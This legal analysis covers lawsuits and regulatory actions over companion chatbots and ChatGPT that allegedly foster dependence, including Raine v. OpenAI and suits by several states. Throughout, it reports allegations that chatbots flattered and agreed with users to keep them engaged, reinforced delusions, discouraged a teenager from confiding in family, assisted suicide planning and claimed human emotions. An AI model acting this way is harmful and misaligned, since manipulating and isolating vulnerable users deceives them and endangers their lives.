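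According to AEI, if the First Amendment protects chatbot output, most injury claims would probably fail unless they met the Supreme Court's test for incitement, which covers speech meant to produce imminent lawless action and likely to do so. Claims about dependence would do worse under this test than almost any others, because a companion that begs a user to stay for another hour is not inciting anything unlawful. AEI's prediction may be too sweeping, since people can still sue over defamation and fraud, which also consist of words. But those claims require a false statement, which a plea like "please don't go" does not obviously contain.

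### What four precedents suggest

*Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) is the best precedent for the companies. The Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. It held that games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, as books do, and that a player's ability to influence the story does not remove First Amendment protection. Role-play with a Daenerys character fits this description quite well.

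In *Brown*, the Court also wanted proof that violent games cause aggression, but California relied on studies that found correlations. Much of the research on chatbots and isolation would fail because it is also correlational. The randomized trial by Kirk and colleagues would do better because it can test causation, but it found no measurable effect on health.

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws limiting how social media companies moderate posts, is more useful to plaintiffs. The Court sent both cases back to lower courts, but the majority said that choosing and arranging other people's posts can be expressive. It did not address feeds that respond only to users' behavior and give them whatever they seem to want. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice if a platform's owners "hand the reins"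 to an AI tool. Conway thought Character.AI looked more like the situation Barrett described. Goldman calls Barrett's opinion a "slender reed" because a single justice's concurrence is not the law.

Still, Barrett's question gives courts a way to distinguish between companion chatbots. If employees wrote detailed rules for a character's manner and opinions, the replies partly reflect their choices, so the company has a stronger claim to have expressed something than one that trained its model on whatever kept users talking. Internal documents showing that kind of training could then both support a design claim and undermine the speech defense.

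In May 2025, Goldman wrote that the First Amendment categorically prohibited the government from requiring age checks online, so an app could not be defective for lacking them. A month later, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age verification on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. The Court reasoned that minors have no right to see such material and that the burden on adults is incidental. That reasoning fits a companion app built around sexual role-play fairly well, but not an affectionate companion that never discusses sex, because minors have a right to receive most other speech. *Paxton* also does not help an adult who has passed the age check and become dependent.

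In the fourth case, *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), the highest court in Massachusetts upheld Michelle Carter's conviction for involuntary manslaughter. Carter, then 17, had pressed her boyfriend to kill himself and, when he abandoned the attempt, told him by phone to go back. The court held that the First Amendment did not protect her words because they were part of the crime.

A companion chatbot resembles Carter more than an Ozzy Osbourne song because it addresses one person in private and responds to what that person has just said. But the conviction depended on Carter's recklessness, and a chatbot has no legally recognized state of mind. No one at Character Technologies knew what the Daenerys character was telling Sewell, either. Garcia's argument that no human meant the words helps to show that they are not speech, but it also makes the comparison with Carter harder to sustain. A plaintiff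 would have to show that the company was reckless in releasing the product or continuing to sell it. *Carter* also concerned a death, and no court has extended its reasoning to someone who talked another person into depending on them.

### Limiting time and limiting affection

Plaintiffs prefer to challenge a product's design because courts more readily accept rules that apply regardless of what anyone says. In March 2026, for example, a Minnesota judge let the state's case against TikTok proceed because it concerned "how the app's features are designed," according to *Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against TikTok* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). With companion chatbots, this approach works well for some remedies and badly for others.

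A judge would probably apply *intermediate scrutiny* to a two-hour daily limit on chatbot use, because a court can enforce it by measuring time, without reading any conversation. Under that test, the government needs an important reason for the rule and must not restrict much more speech than necessary. A limit on adults might still fail. A company would compare it to a law that let people read novels for only two hours a day, which few judges would uphold.

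A rule against companion chatbots expressing affection would regulate words because of what they mean. Someone would have to read a chatbot's replies and decide whether "I missed you today" breaks the rule. If the output is speech, the rule would normally face *strict scrutiny*, a test most rules fail. The government would need a compelling reason for the rule and would have to use the least restrictive means of achieving its aim.

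A plaintiff could describe the same demand in technical terms, by objecting to the setting that makes the model warm rather than to any sentence it writes. Judges may accept this, as Conway did when she treated programmed human mannerisms as design. But if the setting is objectionable only because it makes the chatbot express love, the claim still depends on the words. Goldman considers the distinction between design and content illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and because design choices are themselves expressive.

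Goldman goes too far, since a court can judge a clock or an age check without considering the chatbot's replies. But he is right about warmth. This is a problem for claims about dependence, because warmth has the best experimental support as a cause of attachment. He also cites *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which an Illinois court rejected claims that the game platform Roblox had addicted users. The court saw little difference between "addictive" and engaging, and thought free speech protection should be "at its zenith" when expression has a strong effect on people.

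Lawmakers can replace some rules about what a chatbot says with rules about how the app works. A ban on replies that make users feel guilty for leaving would require someone to judge the replies. Lawmakers could instead require the app to end the conversation, without generating another message, when a user presses an exit button. That rule would prevent many of the same replies while regulating almost no content, though it would not help users who never press the button.

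Laws that directly restrict AI output face court challenges before anyone has been harmed. Minnesota has banned tools that generate realistic nude images of identifiable people, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued on free speech grounds days before the ban took effect in August 2026. A federal judge left the ban in force, partly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). In October, an appeals court suspended the ban while it considers xAI's appeal. The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so it does not settle whether the images are speech. A state that banned affectionate chatbots could expect a similar lawsuit and would have a harder time proving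 harm.

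## What must an injured user prove, and is dependence alone enough?

A user who overcomes the Section 230 and free speech defenses must still prove that the chatbot caused an injury and that the law compensates that kind of injury. In suits over a suicide, the parties mostly dispute causation, because death is clearly an injury. An adult who has become dependent but is not otherwise ill will find it harder to prove that the law compensates the injury. No American court seems to have decided whether dependence alone is enough.

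### Causation, step by step

American courts developed the distinction between general and specific causation largely in cases about drugs and chemicals. An expert first has to show that the substance can cause the disease at all, and the judge can exclude the expert's opinion if it has no reliable basis. A chatbot case could end at this stage, before a jury hears it. Evidence that chatbots can make people attached to them would probably be admitted, but evidence that they cause isolation might not be, because most of it is correlational.

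Specific causation means that the product harmed this particular plaintiff, and statistics rarely settle that. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1995), a case about birth defects, the Ninth Circuit reasoned that plaintiffs who rely on statistics alone must show that the drug more than doubled the risk. Otherwise, an affected child would probably have had the defect anyway. The effect in the trial by Kirk and colleagues is well below this threshold. Among people who came to want a warm chatbot more while liking it less, warmth accounts for only about one case in six.

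A plaintiff therefore needs evidence about his own case, and the operator's transcripts may supply it. They could show when he began staying up all night and what the chatbot wrote when he tried to leave.

In California, jurors then decide whether the product was a substantial factor in the harm, the test that the Los Angeles jury applied to Instagram and YouTube. The state's standard jury instructions define this as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm, and it must be more than remote or trivial. A product is usually not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

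The eggshell skull rule makes a defendant responsible for the full harm to an unusually vulnerable person, even if a more resilient person would have been fine. If the person was already ill, however, the defendant pays only for making the illness worse. An operator sued by someone with long-standing depression will therefore dispute how much worse the chatbot made it.

A plaintiff who alleges dependence usually has more steps to prove. He may have to show that a feature made him dependent, that dependence led him to withdraw from other people, and that withdrawal contributed to his illness. The experimental evidence is strongest for the first step, but even there it shows attachment rather than full dependence.

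### When the user dies by suicide

Courts traditionally treated suicide as the dead person's own act, which broke the chain of causation between a defendant's negligence and the death. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* (1881), a passenger was injured in a train collision, became mentally disturbed and killed himself eight months later. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the railroad's negligence was not the legal cause of his death.

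A California appeals court set out two exceptions in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960). Someone whose negligence causes a mental illness can be liable if the illness produces an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide. Someone who intends to cause serious mental distress can be liable if that distress is a substantial factor in the suicide, even if the victim could have resisted the impulse.

Proof of dependence alone doesn't satisfy the first exception, because a person who cannot stop talking to a chatbot may still be able to resist a suicidal impulse. Delusions fit that exception better. The second exception requires intent to cause distress, and a company that trained a chatbot to keep people talking did not necessarily intend to distress them.

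Courts also make an exception for those with a special duty to prevent suicide, such as hospitals treating suicidal patients. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a man who had killed himself sued the pastors who had counseled him. The California Supreme Court held that counselors who are not therapists have no general duty to refer a suicidal person to a professional. An operator could argue that its chatbot is at most a counselor of this kind.

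Plaintiffs can answer that the pastors in *Nally* allegedly did too little, whereas a chatbot that encourages suicide increases the danger. They can also argue that a suicide hardly breaks the chain of causation if the risk of suicide is what made the design careless. A third argument is that the company voluntarily took on a duty. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a claim for negligent undertaking, which applies when someone with no obligation to protect another person starts to do so and does it carelessly. A company that advertises crisis safeguards may expose itself to this claim, though it would be unfortunate if the law gave companies a reason not to offer safeguards.

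### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide in April 2025. In August his parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (Watwe, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). No court has yet tested their allegations.

The parents say Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in the fall of 2024 and that within months it was his closest confidant. They allege that it told him it understood him better than his brother did, discouraged him from telling his mother how he felt, and helped him plan his death. According to their amended complaint, his use rose from a few dozen messages a day in January 2025 to about 300 in April.

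Adam's parents do not seek compensation for his dependence itself. The dependence helps explain why he kept returning to the chatbot, and his alleged isolation helps explain why nobody stepped in. Jurors who believe that ChatGPT displaced the people who might have helped him can more easily find that it was a substantial factor in his death.

OpenAI called the death a tragedy but said the full chat history shows it "was not caused by ChatGPT," according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company says the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It also says he told ChatGPT that he had significant risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it.

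The prompts to seek help are good evidence that OpenAI did not ignore the risk. They may also hurt its case, because a system that detected danger 100 times and continued the conversation could have done something else, such as ending it or alerting a parent. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI published a blog post acknowledging that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, which dependent users are the most likely to have.

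The earlier risk factors are probably the stronger defense. If Adam would have died at about the same time without ChatGPT, it was not a substantial factor in his death. But most people with suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide, so his history alone cannot show that he would have. The parents can argue that he had long been at risk and died because of the chatbot, and the eggshell skull rule would support them.

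In its answer to the complaint, OpenAI also argued that Adam had broken its terms of use. The terms barred people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and barred all users from bypassing safeguards or seeking help with self-harm. This is the weakest of the three arguments. In product liability, misuse generally defeats a claim only if the maker could not have foreseen it, and OpenAI could easily foresee that teenagers would use ChatGPT without asking their parents. California also lets minors cancel most contracts. Evidence that Adam deliberately evaded a safeguard might still persuade jurors to assign him part of the blame, which would reduce the damages.

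Lawyers in a newer case, *Habib*, have tried from the start to rule out the argument about earlier risk factors. Tech Justice Law (2026) says that Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died after three months of conversations with ChatGPT, had no history of mental health problems, and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If that is accurate, OpenAI will have fewer alternative explanations than in *Raine*. But the press release describes only "a few conversations," so what the chatbot wrote may matter more in *Habib* than dependence.

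### The coordinated California cases

*Raine* is now part of the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431), the coordinated proceeding in San Francisco. One judge manages the exchange of evidence and the legal motions for every case, but the cases can still go to trial separately. OpenAI supported this arrangement, but Adam's parents opposed it, perhaps because they had sued first and did not want to wait for the others.

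Most of the first cases concern adults. The petition that led to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) covered eight suits, and only two involved minors. Three of the six adults had died, including Zane Shamblin, 23, and Joe Ceccanti, 48. The other three, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, are suing over their own injuries. All eight suits concern GPT-4o, the version of ChatGPT current in spring 2025, and harms that arose in or after April of that year.

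The petition alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster "harmful psychological dependency" through persistent memory, human-like mannerisms, flattery, a tendency to prolong conversations, and constant availability that could replace human relationships. But it does not describe dependence as anyone's injury. For Madden, Brooks and Irwin, the alleged injury is "AI-related delusional disorder," accompanied in two cases by suicidal thoughts. Psychiatric manuals recognize delusional disorder, though not an AI-related kind, so these plaintiffs allege something close to an established diagnosis.

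Later suits mostly do the same. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, helped file four more in October 2026 and expects them to join the proceeding. Two of the new plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that ChatGPT caused psychosis after months of manipulation. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a similar suit by a man with bipolar disorder, who says the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking.

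Paul Hebert's suit comes closer to a claim based on dependence alone because the harm it alleges built up gradually, but it still centers on a crisis in May 2025, when the chatbot allegedly told him to lock himself in his home while he had a gun. He also alleges that he sent OpenAI four written notices that he was suicidal and got no reply. Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm* (2026) reports that he is representing himself because, by his account, none of the plaintiffs' firms he approached would take the case. The firms may have had many reasons, but lawyers who work for a share of the damages usually prefer cases that involve a death or a diagnosis.

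The February order paused all the cases until a new judge took over. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). There appears to be no ruling yet on whether ChatGPT caused anyone's injury, and no trial date.

### A murder-suicide that needs two causal arguments

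Lawsuits over two related deaths show how precisely a plaintiff may have to define the harm. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. The complaints allege that he had talked to ChatGPT for hundreds of hours, and that it reinforced his belief that people close to him were watching him and trying to kill him. His mother's estate sued in state court, in a case that is now part of the San Francisco proceeding. Soelberg's estate sued in federal court.

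OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the second case because it largely overlapped with the first. He refused on April 13, 2026. Federal courts may defer to a parallel state case only in exceptional circumstances. Daily Journal reports that he found "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything in the federal one.

His reasons are relevant to causation. He wrote that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams' death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it did so in a way that caused Soelberg's suicide, as quoted in Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. A failure-to-warn claim also depends on which risk the company knew about, and OpenAI might have known that users could harm themselves without knowing that they might attack others. Similarly, a company could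 know that some users become suicidal without knowing that others will become dependent and lose their friends. A plaintiff who sues over dependence should therefore look for company records about dependence.

The mother was not the user, so her estate has a problem that the son's does not. In a suit over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This defense matters less for people dependent on a chatbot, because they mostly harm themselves.

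### Distress and lost income without another injury

American courts are reluctant to award damages for emotional distress when a defendant was merely careless and the plaintiff has no physical injury. Distress is common, hard to measure and easy to exaggerate, and judges worry about unlimited lawsuits. Plaintiffs can recover for distress that accompanies a physical injury, such as a broken leg, but they need a special reason to recover for distress alone.

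California is more willing than most states to allow claims for emotional distress without physical injury. In *Molien v. Kaiser Foundation Hospitals* (1980), doctors wrongly diagnosed a woman with syphilis and told her to inform her husband, and the marriage broke down. The state's Supreme Court let the husband sue for serious emotional distress even though he had no physical injury. It defined distress as serious if a reasonable, "normally constituted" person could not cope with it. That definition is a problem for vulnerable users, because the company can reply that most people cope with its chatbot.

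The California Supreme Court limited claims for emotional distress in *Potter v. Firestone Tire and Rubber* (1993), holding that people have no general duty to avoid carelessly causing others distress. The plaintiff must show that the defendant breached some other duty, such as one arising from a special relationship. Florida, where Megan Garcia sued, usually requires a physical impact, though its courts have made exceptions.

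Strict product liability also requires more than dependence, because section 402A of the *Restatement* covers physical harm to people or their property. A claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress requires outrageous conduct, and the federal judge in Garcia's case dismissed that claim even though a child had died.

Plaintiffs' best general argument may come from the newer *Restatement (Third) of Torts*. It would allow recovery for serious emotional harm caused by carelessness in certain activities and relationships especially likely to cause such harm. Traditional examples include wrongly telling someone that a relative has died and mishandling a body. Selling an emotional relationship seems a natural addition to the list. Courts have been slow to expand the list, though, and not every state follows the *Restatement*.

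The *economic loss rule* limits negligence claims for financial losses. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, local businesses sued the gas company over lost income. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that they could not recover in negligence because they had suffered neither personal injury nor property damage. A dependent user who loses his job faces a similar obstacle. He can claim lost wages if they result from a recognized illness, but otherwise they are probably a purely economic loss.

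### Gamblers and gamers

People who could not stop using a legal product have brought claims before, and American casinos have usually won these cases. In *Caesars Riverboat Casino v. Kephart* (2010), a woman who lost $125,000 in one night alleged that the casino knew she was a compulsive gambler and had lured her with free travel, meals and a hotel room. The Indiana Supreme Court held that the casino had no common-law duty to protect her, because the state already regulated casinos in detail and let problem gamblers put themselves on an exclusion list.

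Psychiatrists recognized compulsive gambling as a disorder long before that case, so a diagnosis does not guarantee that a user's claim will succeed. Users can more easily distinguish the case on regulation, because most states have nothing like a casino code for companion chatbots. As legislatures pass more chatbot laws, operators may start to argue that those laws, like the casino code, exclude other duties.

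The English case *Calvert v William Hill* (2008) is closer to what a dependent chatbot user might experience. Graham Calvert asked the bookmaker William Hill to close his account and refuse his bets, but it let him keep betting and he lost around £2 million. The judges accepted that the company had taken on a duty by agreeing to exclude him from telephone betting, and that it had broken that duty. He still lost the case because they concluded that he would have ruined himself with other bookmakers anyway.

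An operator could likewise argue that the user would have found a rival app anyway. But a user may be attached to one companion that remembers two years of his life, whereas a gambler can place much the same bet anywhere. The operator's argument is less believable the harder it worked to make its companion irreplaceable.

Video game suits have had mixed results. Craig Smallwood alleged that he had played the online game *Lineage II* for 20,000 hours over five years, or about 11 hours a day, and could barely wash, dress or talk to his family. He said he had needed three weeks in the hospital. In *Smallwood v. NCsoft* (2010), a federal judge in Hawaii dismissed several of his claims but let his negligence claims continue. At that early stage, the court assumed his allegations were true. In *Angelilli*, the court rejected addiction claims against Roblox, partly on free speech grounds. *Smallwood*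 helps chatbot plaintiffs more, but its plaintiff alleged a hospital stay as well as compulsive use.

### A man of 34 who cannot stop

Suppose an isolated 34-year-old man in California talks to a chatbot on a dedicated companion app for six hours a day. He stops seeing his two remaining friends, and his employer fires him for repeated lateness. He has no diagnosed illness and has never been suicidal. He sues the operator for negligence.

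The user must first show that the operator owed him a *duty*. The operator will cite *Potter* to argue that it had no general duty to protect an adult from distress. He will answer that the operator sold him a relationship, encouraged him to confide in the companion and saw how much he was using it. A judge might accept this, especially if the companion was advertised to lonely people, but no precedent requires it and *Nally* supports the operator. His case would be stronger if he had told the operator that he couldn't stop.

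*Breach* is easier to prove if the product does something objectionable. If the companion pleads with the user whenever he says goodbye, for example, he can propose a cheap alternative design and point out that the pleading does little for users. Breach is harder to prove if the companion is only warm, patient and always available, because other customers pay for those qualities. Six hours of daily use does not by itself show that the operator was careless.

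*Causation* depends on the sequence of events, and the user was already isolated when he downloaded the app. He has the best chance of proving it for the lost job, because chat logs might show him talking to the companion until 4 a.m. before each late arrival and trying several times to quit. It is harder to prove that the app ended his friendships, since people in their thirties lose touch for many reasons and he may have turned to the app because his friends had stopped calling. Jurors might also assign him part of the fault, since he is an adult who chose to keep using it.

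The claim is most likely to fail on damage. Courts normally compensate the loss of friends only as a consequence of some other injury, and the economic loss rule is an obstacle to recovering his lost wages. That leaves emotional distress, which must be serious, and a dependent user may be fairly content while using the app, at least until he notices what he has given up. California does not strictly require a diagnosis, but without one he would need convincing evidence that he could not cope. A judge could dismiss the case on this ground, or for lack of a duty, without deciding whether the app was defective.

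Small changes to the facts could alter the result.

| Change to the facts | Likely effect on his claim |
|---|---|
| A doctor diagnoses major depression and attributes it partly to the app | He has a recognized illness and can claim lost wages as a consequence; duty and causation remain in dispute |
| He asked the operator to lock his account, it agreed, and it let him back in | His argument for a duty is much stronger, as in *Calvert* |
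| The companion urged him to quit his job, and he did | The link to the lost job is clearer, but the claim now depends on the companion's words and faces a stronger free speech defense |
| He is 15 | A court would more readily find a duty and would blame him less for continuing, but he would still need a recognized injury |

An injured user can quite easily prove one small loss, the price of his subscription. Many of the suits against OpenAI also invoke California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court order a company to return money it obtained through unfair or deceptive practices and to stop those practices. He might get back a year's fees and, more usefully, win an order requiring the company to let people leave the companion. But he could not recover lost wages or damages for loneliness under that law.

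## What can attorneys general and consumer regulators do?

State attorneys general can sue chatbot companies under consumer protection law. That law targets business practices, so they do not have to trace one person's breakdown to one product. They can therefore sue even when a user who cannot stop talking to a chatbot would struggle to win damages because he has no diagnosed illness. At least 11 states have used consumer protection law to sue OpenAI since June 2026, and Kentucky has sued Character Technologies. The claims in these suits are still allegations, and no court appears to have ruled in any of them yet.

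### Deception and unfairness

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces a federal ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices." Most states have a similar law, which the attorney general enforces.

A practice is *deceptive* if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone came to harm. If a company aims its marketing at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. The agency's 1983 policy statement gives the example of terminally ill people, who may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims of a cure. Lonely people may be similarly susceptible to an app's promise of a friend who cares.

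A practice is *unfair* if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. A practice can be unfair even if the company said nothing false. State tests vary, and some states still use an older, broader standard based on whether a practice is oppressive or unscrupulous.

Both tests concern what is likely to happen to consumers in general. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said that no specific incident in his state led him to sue OpenAI, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). A private plaintiff who could point to no specific incident would lose. The experimental evidence is also more useful to a state. One user would struggle to show that a warm persona more than doubled his own risk, but an attorney general could argue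 that a modest average effect matters when millions of people use the product.

Attorneys general can usually demand documents before they sue, whereas private plaintiffs generally have to survive a motion to dismiss first. In June 2026 a coalition of attorneys general was requesting information from OpenAI, which said it was cooperating (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026). New York and California lead the investigation, which covers user engagement, data practices and the treatment of minors, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*. These officials may be the first outsiders to learn what OpenAI knows about users' attachment to its chatbots.

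### How penalties add up

Most of these laws let a court fine a company for each violation, and a popular product can produce many violations. Oregon is seeking at least $2.035 billion from OpenAI, according to *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (Duncan, 2026). State law allows up to $25,000 for each willful violation, so that sum is the maximum penalty for exactly 81,400 violations, although the state may have calculated it another way.

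The total penalty depends on what the court counts as one violation, which could be each misleading advertisement, each teenager who signed up without a parent's permission, or each conversation. Florida, which also sued OpenAI, alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT. It seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). If a court counted 20,000 of these children as one violation each, the maximum would be $200 million.

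These are opening demands, and judges can set much lower penalties. But the New Mexico jury counted 75,000 violations by Meta, which shows that a jury can accept such numbers. Penalties usually go to the state, so a user who lost a job or a marriage would receive none of the money.

### The eight suits of October 14, 2026

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on the same day, each in its own state court. The states share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints.

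The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, especially parents, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They allege that the company created a false impression of safety with its nonprofit status, which it has largely abandoned, and with a pledge, which it did not keep, to devote more of its computing power to safety research. They also object to the age ratings of 12+ and 13+ that OpenAI claimed for its app. The ratings look like the best basis for a deception claim because parents use them to decide what a child may download, whereas few parents choose a chatbot based on how its maker allocates computing power.

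The states cite some OpenAI models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulates users to increase engagement and build dependency. Arizona also alleges something close to isolation, that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

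However, most of the injuries in these complaints are physical or could lead to physical harm, such as suicide, violence, dangerous medical advice and delusions. As in *Raine*, dependency mainly helps explain how users came to be at risk, so the states could win without a judge deciding whether fostering dependency is itself unlawful.

The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent and without adequately checking whether users are children. Montana brings claims under its privacy law. These data claims may be the easiest to prove, because a court can examine OpenAI's records of consent without deciding what effect a conversation had on anyone. They would do little about dependence, though, since a company can obtain valid consent and still make a chatbot that fosters it.

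The suits cover so many other issues that dependency could receive little attention. Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, and Idaho warns of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse." The states want fines of up to $50,000 per violation, deletion of user data and limits on the testing of advanced models, according to Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026). Depending on its wording, an order to delete data might also erase a chatbot's memory of its users, which some dependent users would find distressing.

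### OpenAI's reply and its protections for teenagers

OpenAI responded to the states' lawsuit by saying that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). It also wants states to make rules for the whole AI industry, "not just one company."

OpenAI requires users to be at least 13 and to have a parent's permission if they are under 18. It has safeguards to reduce teenagers' exposure to self-harm, violence, eating disorders and explicit sexual content, and it reminds people to take breaks during long sessions, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). The parental controls it introduced in September 2025 let parents set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off its memory. In August 2026 it added ChatGPT for Teens, a version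 with stronger protections around subjects such as suicide and sex.

The time limits and memory setting are the most relevant to dependence, but they work only if a parent uses them. Oregon alleges that OpenAI often fails to confirm that a parent has given permission. It also alleges that the new version did not alert parents when children asked about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and that teenagers can easily bypass its safeguards. Common Sense Media said in October that some of the protections do not work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it can offer teenagers a safe product.

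OpenAI also says that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity. This is good evidence that the typical teenager is not dependent, but a small group could still be heavy users. If 5% of teenagers used ChatGPT for three hours a day and the rest for six minutes, the average would still be under 15 minutes. Teenagers who use a chatbot for homework may also confide in it, and Shi and colleagues argue that many people drift into emotional support from this kind of practical use.

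Fortune points out that all of the eight states' allegations may concern events before August 2026. OpenAI's new protections would not excuse earlier deception, but they could persuade a judge that the company no longer needs a court order to change its product. However, states can test whether each new assurance to parents is true, which is partly what Oregon is doing.

### Florida's complaint

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) is unusually detailed about dependence. Besides deception and unfairness, the state alleges negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. It is also suing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that he personally chose which ChatGPT features to release. The state says explicitly that it brings no federal claims, probably to keep the case in Florida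 state court.

Florida's deception claim relies on OpenAI's marketing. The state cites posts that presented ChatGPT as safe for teenagers by default, and advertisements that showed it managing a farm or a family business without disclosing that it makes mistakes. OpenAI can point to its warnings to users that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which helped it win the radio host's defamation case. But a warning inside the app does not necessarily correct a misleading advertisement, and parents would not learn from a warning about factual errors that a child might become attached to the chatbot.

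Florida alleges that OpenAI made ChatGPT unlikely to tell users "no" in order to draw them into deeper conversations. It cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no." It also alleges that ChatGPT imitates empathy to "supplant human relationships," refers to itself in the first person, and suggests further topics to keep people talking. According to the state, longer conversations give OpenAI more training data and lead users to buy subscriptions.

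The main example is Allan Brooks, who is suing OpenAI himself. ChatGPT allegedly convinced him over several weeks that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery, and told him he would need a paid subscription to develop it, which he bought immediately. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found in the chat logs that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. Brooks is Canadian, so he is not one of the consumers Florida is protecting, but the state can still use his logs because its claim is about how ChatGPT behaves with any user.

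Brooks's subscription is useful evidence because it ties emotional manipulation to a financial loss, which consumer law has long recognized as a harm. It does not show that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter people into paying, because a model trained to please users might agree that they need more computing power even if no one intended to sell them anything.

Some of Florida's evidence about dependence is weak. The state writes that about half of users have turned to AI for psychological support in the past year, but the survey it cites covered only people with ongoing mental health conditions who already used AI. Most of the research it presents on "reliance" concerns thinking skills, such as whether students who write essays with ChatGPT remember what they wrote. A student can rely on a chatbot for essays without being emotionally attached to it.

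Florida also argues that ChatGPT meets the unfairness test because its dangers outweigh "any benefits" of using it. That is hard to prove for a product that people use for everything from recipes to computer code. The state would have an easier task if it compared only the risks and benefits of ChatGPT's flattery. The state also argues that users cannot avoid the harm because OpenAI does nothing to make them aware of it. OpenAI could answer that argument by adding a warning. It would be harder to answer an argument that users become dependent, because a warning may not help someone who already cannot stop.

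In response to the suit, OpenAI said that minors need "significant protection" and that it had put industry-leading protections in place, according to Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026).

### Texas, Oregon, Kentucky and British Columbia

Texas sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on October 23, 2026, partly under a state law on children's online safety. Its petition makes the most direct deception claim about companionship, alleging that ChatGPT "falsely represents itself as having human emotions and characteristics" to earn users' trust and keep them engaged (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT*, 2026).

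This theory resembles Garcia's claim that Character.AI's characters insisted they were real people, which Judge Conway allowed to proceed. OpenAI can reply that reasonable adults know ChatGPT is software, but someone who knows that can still believe the software cares about them, and that belief could affect whether they keep paying. Disclosure defeats the theory, because a user could hardly claim that a chatbot had deceived him if it had clearly and repeatedly told him that it had no feelings, however dependent he became.

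Texas wants OpenAI to block minors from ChatGPT and to get a court-appointed evaluator's approval for new models (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). Neither measure is aimed at dependent adults, although an evaluator could in principle test new models for manipulation.

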